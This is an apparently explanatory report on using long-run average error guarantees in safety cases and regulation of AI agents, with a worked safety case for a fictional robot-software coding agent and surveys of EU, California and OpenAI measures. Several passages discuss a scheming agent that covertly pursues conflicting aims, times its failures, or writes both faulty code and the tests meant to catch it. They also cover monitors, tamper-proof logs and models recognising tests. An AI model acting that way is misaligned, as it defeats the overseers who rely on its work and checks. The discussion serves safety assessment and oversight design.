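| Hard running budget that saves at most 5 errors | Prompt feedback; deferral never fails | Good: at most 15 errors in any 1,000 rounds | The first 99 decisions, and more after errors |
| Conformal risk control, as in CORA | New actions resemble the calibration sample | None | Needless interventions of 0.4 per cent on harmless tasks and 19 per cent on harmful ones |
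| Conformal Policy Control | A safe policy; a stable mix of situations | Partial: limits how much likelier any action becomes than under the safe policy | None, but the agent stays closer to its old behaviour |
| Bayesian harm bound | The true theory is on the list; accurate weights | Strong, because it limits every decision | Unmeasured, and probably high in unfamiliar situations |

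## What can a safety case rest on an average error guarantee?

A safety case starts from a top claim, a statement about how safe the system is, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case for an AI coding agent. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. RobotCorp, the company that wants to use the agent, is fictional, but the draft is detailed enough to show where an average error guarantee would fit.

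### A coding agent at a robot maker

RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories, and its chief executive wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Barrett and colleagues define unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The claim covers three months, but they count harm over the whole life of the products containing the agent's code. If the agent ran day and night, the target would be about 5 in 100 million per hour, which falls within level 3 of the IEC standard.

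They divide the 1 in 10,000 among three sources of harm, allocating 1 in 20,000 to human malice, 1 in 40,000 to the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 to scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's. They leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases and develop only the scheming branch in detail.

For harm through the robots' software, that branch has three supports. The first is that the agent lacks the ability to scheme. The second is a set of checks that should catch harmful code before it enters the product. Every change must match an approved requirement, several automated tools examine it, and another analysis checks for an attack that the agent has spread over many small changes. Two people review changes that affect safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. The third support is a set of physical limits built into the robot,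 which should prevent injury even if harmful code gets through.

A team of four developed the case over 12 weeks, playing the roles of safety expert and decision-maker. They started from Google DeepMind's published safety case for the same model, but found that it relied on Google's own oversight and on a harm threshold that they took to be above $1 billion. They now expect to drop the first support, which came from DeepMind's case. There is no evidence yet for the new code checks. The team lists 18 unresolved or partly resolved objections, including that the 1 in 10,000 target has no derivation and that the checks could fail in the same way.

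The team therefore changed the draft's question from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should keep paying for controls and evidence that might justify deployment later.

### Where the average fits

An average error guarantee belongs mainly in the branch of a safety case that covers mistakes. It offers little protection against scheming, because an agent could work well for months and then fail at a time it chooses.

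Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day for 90 days under adaptive conformal inference, with a target error rate of 0.1 per cent and a step size of 0.005. Fang's bound then limits it to at most 901 errors in 900,000 actions, provided the checks detect every error and deferral never fails. If each error takes an engineer 20 minutes to repair, RobotCorp can budget about 300 hours for repairs. This claim about routine quality is sound and needs no assumption about how the agent's work will change.

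The same guarantee caps the number of errors reviewers must repair but not the number of decisions the agent defers to them, since an agent that defers everything also meets the target. With these settings, one error while the level is at 0.001 forces the agent to defer its next 799 actions, nearly two hours' worth. The operator therefore has to estimate the number of deferrals from trials.

The limit of 901 can also help a barrier's designer decide how many alerts the barrier must handle. If every dangerous error counts as an error, the barrier will face at most 901 demands in the 90 days. This figure is pessimistic, but the designer can use it without knowing what share of errors is dangerous.

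A supplier could offer an average error guarantee as part of a component safety case, which customers would build into their own safety cases. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers provide component cases with explicit conditions of use. For an average error guarantee, those conditions would include the definition of an error, how quickly results must reach the controller, and how reliable the customer's reviewers must be, since a customer who buys the agent does not also get the supplier's reviewers.

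### From errors to harm

To connect the average to the top claim, suppose that 1 per cent of the errors are dangerous and that an independent barrier misses one dangerous error in 1,000. Treating the error rate as exactly 0.1 per cent, the expected number of harmful events in 90 days is

900,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.009.

The chance of at least one such event is therefore at most 0.9 per cent, even if the errors arrive in clusters. This bound is 90 times the target of 1 in 10,000. The example concerns mistakes, for which the allowance in the RobotCorp case is only 1 in 40,000, and the bound is 360 times that allowance.

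To meet the full target, RobotCorp could cut the error rate from 0.1 to about 0.001 per cent, or find a barrier that misses only one dangerous error in 90,000. It could also add a second barrier that misses one in 90, if the two barriers fail independently.

The average error guarantee supplies only the error rate in this calculation. The dangerous share and the barrier's miss rate need separate evidence, which accumulates slowly. After 90 days, the company might have seen nine dangerous errors. At 95 per cent confidence, that count is consistent with a true average of nearly 16 every 90 days, so the dangerous share could be about 1.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

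Now suppose 5 per cent of dangerous errors also defeat the barrier through a common cause. For example, the agent might misread a requirement and then write both the faulty code and the test that should have caught it. Of the nine dangerous errors, an average of 0.45 would get through this way. If these failures occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 36 per cent, or 3,600 times the target. Improving the barrier's performance on other errors would barely change this figure.

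If the common-cause failures arrive together, harm is less likely in any given quarter but worse when it happens. For example, if 45 of them occurred at once in one quarter out of a hundred, the expected number per quarter would still be 0.45, and the chance of any harm would be 1 per cent, which is 100 times the target.

To keep the total within the target, the barrier must let through fewer than one dangerous error in 90,000, whatever the reason. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, it would have to stop about 270,000 dangerous errors without a miss, by the 3/p rule for rare failures. At nine a quarter, the agent would take 7,500 years to produce that many. Engineers can test the barrier much faster by planting faults, but these may be easier to catch than the agent's own errors.

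RobotCorp plans to plant faults, measure whether its tools miss the same ones, and have attackers try again after learning what the tools rejected. When Barrett and colleagues count how many different tools check the code, they also exclude any tool the agent helped build. They warn that if the agent contributes to the tools, "the tools' blind spots align by construction".

### What holds without independence

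Some claims hold regardless of how the failures depend on one another. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of protection for an agent. The user layer checks that a plan fits the request and the rules. The operational layer checks that engineers have approved the agent for the current conditions, and the functional layer controls each movement or action as it happens. In the paper's example, a care robot visits three rooms. The user layer rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on, the operational layer keeps the robot out of a room during a clinical procedure, and the functional layer limits the force of the robot's arm.

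The system counts as safe only if all three layers hold. If their probabilities of holding are p_U, p_O and p_F, then

chance that the system is safe ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

If each of the three layers holds with probability 99 per cent, all three hold with probability at least 97 per cent, however their failures are related. Assuming independence would raise this only to 97.03 per cent. These percentages are hypothetical, and Bensalem and colleagues also use illustrative estimates, not measurements, in their example.

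A top claim of 1 in 10,000 could therefore give each layer a failure allowance of 1 in 30,000. RobotCorp's allocations also add up in this way, so they remain valid even if malice, mistakes and scheming are related, provided every kind of harm appears in some branch. Barrett and colleagues assign cases with several causes to the branch of the main cause, but they have not tested this rule on such cases, for example a malicious employee working with a scheming agent.

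Bensalem and colleagues also present a tighter bound, which adds the chances that each pair of layers fails together. As stated, it is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose one fault has a 1 per cent chance of disabling all three layers, and nothing else can go wrong. Each pair then fails together 1 per cent of the time. Adding these chances to the simpler bound of 97 per cent gives a 100 per cent chance of safety, when the true figure is 99 per cent. Adding the chances for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which here is exactly 99 per cent.

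With a backup barrier, harm requires both a dangerous error and a barrier failure. Unless we assume something about how the two are related, the barrier might fail on exactly the actions where the agent makes a dangerous error. So an operator who knows only how often the barrier fails on typical requests can't claim that it prevents any harm.

| What the operator knows about the barrier | Expected harmful events in 90 days |
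|---|---|
| It fails on one typical request in 1,000, with unknown dependence on the agent's errors | Up to 9 |
| It misses 5 per cent of dangerous errors through a common cause and one in 1,000 of the rest | 0.46 |
| It misses one in 1,000 of the agent's own dangerous errors | 0.009 |

The last row does not need an assumption of independence. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of harm on an action is the chance of a dangerous error multiplied by the chance that the barrier fails given that error. A miss rate measured on the agent's actual dangerous errors already includes the effect of any common cause. Bensalem and colleagues also favour this form, in which engineers estimate the chance that each layer succeeds given that the earlier layers have succeeded.

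They acknowledge that estimating such probabilities is an open problem, partly because an agent's steps depend on one another and partly because uncertainty grows as engineers combine more layers.

If several layers use the same language model, one flaw may also disable them all. In the three-layer design, a calculation that assumes independent failures then overestimates the risk, because three layers failing on the same run produce one unsafe run instead of three. For an agent and a backup barrier, the same assumption underestimates the risk, because the barrier fails when the agent does. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models, but note that these share much of their training data. They also suggest basing the functional layer on a separate model of the physical system.

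### Confidence in a chain of claims

Even a correct calculation leaves doubt about its inputs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a probability stated within a claim from confidence in the claim itself. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow and past forecasts were right 95 per cent of the time, that 95 per cent describes how far to trust the forecast. Likewise, a company might be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000.

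Part of a safety case about whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks had seven components, all of which had to be true. Being 95 per cent confident in the overall claim required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. Multiplying the confidence levels gives this figure if the doubts are independent. Adding the doubts, about 0.7 percentage points for each component, gives the same figure without that assumption.

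If a safety case has seven components, each held with 95 per cent confidence, multiplying the confidences gives about 70 per cent for the whole case, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100 gives 65 per cent. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. Barrett and colleagues think such levels would be very hard to reach for judgements about uncertain future events.

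The remaining doubt about a safety argument can add far more risk than the argument's stated figure. Suppose a company is 95 per cent confident in its argument that the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. If the chance would be 1 in 100 were the argument wrong, the overall chance is about 6 in 10,000, six times the stated figure. If harm were certain whenever the argument was wrong, the overall chance would be just over 5 per cent.

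Several separate arguments for the same claim can give more confidence than a single argument. Two arguments that each justify 90 per cent confidence leave only 1 per cent doubt if their errors are independent. If both rest on the same mistaken assumption, the second adds no support. RobotCorp's physical limits are valuable because they are meant to work even if everyone has misjudged the code.

### OpenAI's proposal

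OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

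The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, describes proposed safeguards for training, containing and monitoring models. Under these proposals, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and track whether models recognise tests. Developers should also attack their own isolated test environments to find weaknesses, and keep agents' records where nobody can alter them. A live monitor should catch a high proportion of harmful actions and be able to pause a run automatically.

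The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers should review each case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for example to train or grade other models.

These measures mostly concern the parts of the barrier calculation that an average error guarantee leaves out. A monitor that catches 99.9 per cent of harmful actions would have the example's miss rate of one in 1,000. Secure records would help prevent the log tampering described earlier. But a pause prevents only later harm, and the proposal covers training, not deployment.

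In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, organised its protections into four layers and required a safety review before each new stage of a model's development. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, and increasingly on alignment and system controls as a model gains access to the outside world. The layers reduce dependence on any one safeguard, but they don't support a numerical claim until someone measures how often they fail together.

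In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubted that the September proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put developers far ahead of current practice.

### Are numerical top claims meaningful?

The best reason to state a numerical target is that other people can check whether the safety argument meets it. If RobotCorp said only that the agent in the barrier calculation had an acceptable level of risk, it would be hard to prove otherwise. With a target of 1 in 10,000, other people can see that the calculation falls short by a factor of 90. Numbers can also be used to identify which doubts matter most and when further safety work would add little, as Barrett and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper on confidence.

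A company can also choose how strong a claim to make. It might claim that a system poses no cyber risk, which it can barely support, or make a weaker claim that it can support well, such as that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the weaker claim might deserve more confidence. The weaker claim also shows the decision-maker how much risk remains.

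On the other side, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects such cases to rest on unprincipled judgements made under strong pressure to continue, so companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. His objection applies to safety cases in general, but a numerical guarantee could make the problem worse by making a guess look like a measurement.

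The experience of Barrett and colleagues partly supports him. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, and tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate, and similar models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Frontier AI also has no standard for how much checking a given level of risk requires.

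Numerical claims are most defensible for ordinary mistakes, because engineers can count these mistakes and test a barrier against similar ones. Such claims are weakest for scheming, because the agent's past error rate is little guide to the risk. RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 40,000 for scheming is useful as a design budget, because the team must then state what each safeguard has to achieve, but it is not an estimate of how likely the agent is to scheme.

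### What the writer must add

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case concerns a system in a given context. The proof behind adaptive conformal inference doesn't describe that context, so the writer of the safety case has to add it through side-claims, which state the conditions under which a step in the argument is valid. The side-claims for the coding agent might look like this.

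| Side-claim | Example | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | At most 1 per cent of errors are dangerous, under a written definition of harm | The agent moves from display software to the code that controls a robot's arm |
| Window limit | Any 10,000 consecutive actions contain at most 11 errors | Test results arrive too late for the controller to react |
| Dependence | The barrier misses fewer than one in 90,000 of the agent's own dangerous errors, whatever the cause | The agent wrote some of the tests |
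| Monitoring | Checks find at least 95 per cent of errors, using records that the agent cannot alter | A fault appears only after customers have used the robot for years |
| Stop rule | Three dangerous errors in a day suspend the agent's right to change the product | Engineers need hours to recognise an error as dangerous |

The window limit follows from the earlier formula for capped controllers, with the level capped at 0.005. Without a cap, the agent could make up to 210 errors in 10,000 actions and still meet its average error guarantee. Some of the stronger guarantees described earlier could support a stricter limit.

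The stop rule in the table would rarely interrupt normal work. At an average of one dangerous error every ten days, independent errors would produce three in a day about once in 18 years. A cluster of errors would trigger the rule quickly, but at 10,000 actions a day, a ten-minute delay would allow about 70 more actions. If all 70 were dangerous, even a barrier that independently missed one in 1,000 would let through an average of 0.07 harmful events, 700 times the target for the whole quarter.

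RobotCorp's design reduces this risk by holding every code change until it passes the checks. The claim applies only to a specific model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these is altered, the agent is allowed to propose code but not to add it to the product until engineers repeat the validation.

Stopping the agent does not fix faulty code in robots that customers already own. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent has schemed, the company must audit every released version that contains the agent's work and recall or repair the robots running any version that fails. Until then, the people working beside those robots depend on the physical limits.

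## What could a regulator require or accept?

The European Union and California have adopted rules for advanced AI, but none of the provisions below sets a maximum error rate for an agent. Companies mostly choose their own thresholds, explain them and report serious incidents. A regulator could accept a long-run average error guarantee as part of a company's evidence or write one into a new rule, but either way it would have to decide what else to ask for.

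### What current rules ask for

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed safety requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used for remote biometric identification or as safety components in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text on risk management, which requires providers to reduce risk until the remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, is "judged to be acceptable". Before selling a system, providers must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined in advance. The article gives no number for the acceptable level of risk or for the thresholds.

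A provider might offer an average error rate as one of these thresholds, but a good agent and a poor one would both meet it, because adaptive conformal inference keeps a poor agent near the target rate by making it defer. A single average also combines all hazards, while Article 9 requires providers to assess each one.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout its life, and the provider must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider could declare a 1 per cent error target there. But the coding agent in an earlier example made 53 errors in a row and still met its average error target, and a court might not call that consistent. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later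 inputs. A controller that adjusts its threshold using the agent's own incomplete logs could create such a loop, although it is unclear whether adjusting a threshold counts as learning.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation also narrows "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. RobotCorp's coding agent would probably not qualify, even though its code controls robots that can injure people.

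Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission reports that most of these developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to meet those duties (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Under the code, reproduced in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be as loose as "moderate". They must then define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. The tiers depend mainly on a model's capabilities, not on how often it makes mistakes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must fix it in advance, so they cannot relax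 it just before a launch.

The code's examples of safeguards include "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". A developer might cite an average error guarantee as one of these. Such a guarantee is quantitative, but it offers little assurance against large-scale harms, which a single failure may be enough to cause. Other parts of the code would do more to limit what a developer could claim from an average. Developers must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would fail, and they must repeat the assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines that justification.

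The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber-security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They may report several similar incidents together, and must include any related pattern of near misses they have found. This could help a regulator notice a cluster of incidents, which a long-run average would hide.

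California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

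Whether losses pass the Act's threshold depends on what counts as a "single incident", as with the criterion for large accidents discussed earlier. If a shared fault made 700 agents each destroy property worth $2 million, the total of $1.4 billion would pass only if the state treated the losses as one incident. The Act's definitions contain no rule for deciding this.

In September 2026, California adopted two laws on AI auditing. The first, SB 813 (reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. Organisations applying for designation propose their own metrics, so one could propose a long-run average error rate. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, but when someone sues over harm, courts may treat an audit that follows a recognised standard as relevant, though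 not conclusive. A company could therefore cite a low average in court after a disaster. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency (CIO Dive).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

| Rule | Maximum error rate | Window for counting errors | Severity classes |
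|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | None; providers define thresholds | None | None, but providers must assess each hazard |
| EU code of practice | None; developers define risk tiers | None | Four groups of incident, with different reporting deadlines |
| California SB 53 | None; developers define thresholds | None | Catastrophic risk, with limits on casualties and losses |
| California SB 813 | None; auditors propose metrics | None | None |

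Rules for automated vehicles come closer to requiring a safety case. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. United Nations rules drawn up for automated driving require manufacturers to provide a safety case and evidence of how they manage safety.

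Vehicle regulators can use such benchmarks because they can count deaths and hours on the road, and have long records of human driving for comparison. Nobody has similar records for agents that edit databases or send payments. The EU figure is also an average. If 100,000 cars each drove 1,000 hours a year, ten deaths a year would meet it, even if all ten happened on the day of a faulty software update. The safety case therefore has to address shared faults separately.

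### The case for an average

An average error rate has advantages for a regulator with few staff. Inspectors can calculate it from an agent's logs without predicting the agent's behavior or agreeing with the operator on a model of the world. The same rule can apply to both an agent that approves refunds and one that writes code. Operators can also comply from the first day, whereas a claim about rare failures may need years of evidence.

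Adaptive conformal inference also lets inspectors check the error log. They can use the identity derived earlier to calculate the exact number of errors from the target, the step size, the number of decisions and the controller's first and last levels. Suppose an operator declares a 1 per cent target and a step size of 0.005, and the controller's level moves from 0.01 to 0.26 over 100,000 decisions. The log must then contain exactly 950 errors, 50 fewer than the target allows. If inspectors find 930, either the records are wrong or the controller did not follow its declared rule. If the operator caps the level, the identity no longer gives the exact count, but inspectors can still replay the updates one by one. The check cannot reveal an error that the operator recorded as a correct decision, because the controller's updates would contain the same mistake as the log.

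A rule based on an average also gives operators a reason to improve their agents, without the regulator having to tell them how. A less accurate agent has to defer more often, and each deferral takes staff time.

### How an operator could game it

All these advantages depend on how the operator counts errors. An operator can often lower the average error rate without making the agent safer, and may do so unintentionally. The following examples use a 1 per cent target.

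The easiest way to lower the average error rate without making the agent safer is to add simple tasks. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 insurance claims a month and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3 per cent. If the operator also has it process 4,000 address changes, all correctly, the rate falls to 0.6 per cent, although the claimants are no better off. If one controller covers both kinds of task, the month's results also raise its level by 0.1, so the agent takes more risks with claims. A separate controller for claims, starting at 0.01 with the usual step size, would have limited the agent to 13 errors on claims that month. A regulator could require a separate controller for each kind of task, but each would allow up to 3 extra errors, so 20 kinds of task could produce 60 extra errors.

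An operator can also hide a bad week by reporting only a yearly average. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a week and normally gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong. In one week, after a faulty update, it gets 20 per cent wrong. It makes 2,000 errors that week and 2,550 in the other 51, so its error rate for the year is only 0.88 per cent. Weekly reports would expose the problem, although a burst of errors that began on Sunday night could be split between two reports. A rolling window, which always covers the latest 10,000 decisions, avoids this.

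Pooling customers has a similar effect. If 99 customers each have 5 errors in 1,000 decisions and another has 400, the overall error rate is 0.9 per cent, but that last customer's rate is 40 per cent, perhaps because its documents are in a language that the agent reads badly. Article 9 requires providers to consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups, and a pooled average could easily hide harm to them. Counting errors separately for each customer solves this for large customers, but the guarantee is weak for small ones. Under Fang's bound, a customer with 200 decisions could have up to 5 errors, or 2.5 per cent.

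Updates give operators an excuse to restart the error count. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions a day, and the operator installs a small update every night and resets the controller to 0.01. The agent could make three errors each morning and defer for the rest of the day. After a year it would have made 1,095 errors in 36,500 decisions, a rate of 3 per cent. Under a single continuous count, it could have made at most 368. There is still a good reason to restart, because a clean record from an old version is weak evidence about a new one. A fair rule would start each new version at the level the old version had reached or the standard starting level, whichever is lower. Excess errors would then carry over to the new version, but unused allowance would not, and the upper bound would still hold across all versions.

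The last method is to leave outcomes unchecked. An operator might check 2,000 of 10,000 decisions, find 10 errors, and divide by all 10,000 to report an error rate of 0.1 per cent, although the rate among the checked decisions was 0.5 per cent. If staff chose which decisions to check, the true rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 80.1 per cent. If they chose at random and recognised every error, the operator could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 0.85 per cent. A regulator should therefore ask how the operator selected decisions for checking, and preferably make the selection itself.

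### Disclosure

None of the rules described above specifically uses a long-run average error guarantee. A duty to disclose would be the easiest new use to introduce, because Article 15 will already require providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy. The terms suggested here and below follow from the mathematics and the practice of other regulators, and are not current law.

An error rate alone would be a poor guide for buyers. Two suppliers could both declare an error rate of 1 per cent, while one supplier's agent deferred 5 per cent of decisions to people and the other's deferred 60 per cent. The second agent would need far more human reviewers. Suppliers should publish the deferral rate alongside the error rate. They should also define an error, state whether the rate covers all decisions or only those the agent took alone, and give the worst error rate over a short window.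 Buyers also need to know what share of outcomes someone checked.

The guarantee can support this use well if the supplier describes it as a limit on errors over a long run. The supplier could not truthfully say that each action has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that presented an average as protection against catastrophe might therefore break the law, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

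### Service quality

A regulator could also set a minimum standard of service for agents whose mistakes are small and easy to reverse, such as those that handle refunds or bookings. The standard would need to measure errors over a rolling window, count them separately for large customers and set a deadline for correcting them. It should also limit how long customers wait for a human when the agent defers, because an operator could otherwise meet the standard by sending nearly every case to an overworked team.

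The guarantee can support such a standard if the controller's level is capped. With a cap of 0.05, the formula for capped controllers allows at most 110 errors in any 10,000 consecutive decisions, or 1.1 per cent. It allows up to 11 errors in any 100 consecutive decisions, or 11 per cent, so the standard should use fairly long windows.

These limits depend on prompt feedback. If outcomes arrive 500 decisions late, the agent could make about 500 more errors before the controller reacted, and the limit for 10,000 decisions would rise to about 6 per cent. The standard would therefore need to set a maximum feedback delay. A regulator could not sensibly apply it to medical advice if most errors were discovered months later.

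### Investigation and suspension

For a regulator deciding when to investigate an agent, the deferral rate is a better warning sign than the average error rate, because the controller keeps the average from rising above its target by making a worse agent defer more. An agent that used to defer 5 per cent of decisions and now defers 40 per cent has a serious problem, even if its error rate is still 1 per cent.

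The regulator could also count errors over short periods, but it would have to choose the threshold carefully. Suppose 500 operators each run an agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of error. Each operator would see about ten errors on a typical day.

| Errors in a day that trigger an investigation | False alarms across 500 operators | Chance of a trigger on a day when the error rate has doubled |
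|---|---|---|
| 21 | About three every four days | 44 per cent |
| 26 | About one every four months | 11 per cent |

The lower threshold might suit an automatic request for information, and the higher one a full investigation. Neither threshold is suitable for severe harm. A single serious incident should trigger an investigation whatever the error rate, just as it already triggers a report under SB 53 and the EU code.

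Legal reporting deadlines are also too long to stop a burst. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take another 20,000 during the code's shortest deadline of two days, and 150,000 during SB 53's usual deadline of 15 days. The operator therefore has to suspend the agent first, through an automatic stop rule like the one in the RobotCorp example. The regulator would approve the rule, test that it works and decide when the agent may restart.

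The long-run guarantee is nearly useless as a trigger, but the records it requires are valuable to a regulator. An operator already has to log every deferral and every known error to run the controller.

### Licences for catastrophic risk

A licence condition for catastrophic risk would need to limit the chance of even one catastrophe. A long-run average error guarantee cannot support such a condition because it always permits at least one error, as shown earlier. If a regulator licensed 50 operators on the basis of this guarantee, all 50 could cause catastrophes and still meet their licence conditions.

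Adding terms would not fix the condition, because the regulator would need the same evidence about dangerous errors and barriers that a safety case requires. Once an operator had supplied that evidence, the long-run average error would add very little.

A regulator can still limit the damage without knowing how likely a failure is. It can ask how much harm a shared fault could do before someone stopped it. Suppose 200 agents can each make 1,000 payments an hour, up to £500 each, and the operator needs ten minutes to shut them down. The greatest possible loss is

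200 × 1,000 × £500 × 1/6 hour = about £16.7 million.

If the bank also refuses to pay out more than £100,000 in any hour for the whole fleet, the loss during those ten minutes cannot exceed £100,000. Inspectors can test this limit by submitting payments above it. The limit holds even if every agent fails at once, as long as the agents cannot change it or reach the money in another way.

This approach is harder to apply to other catastrophes, such as a leaked pathogen design or malicious code that spreads to other companies, because nobody can put a simple cap on the harm. For such risks, a regulator could refuse to license an agent with the relevant access until the operator had shown that the barriers would hold. That might keep some useful agents out of service for years, and an operator with a long record of low average error would have good reason to complain. But the regulator would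 expect to see a low average whether or not the agent was about to cause a disaster.
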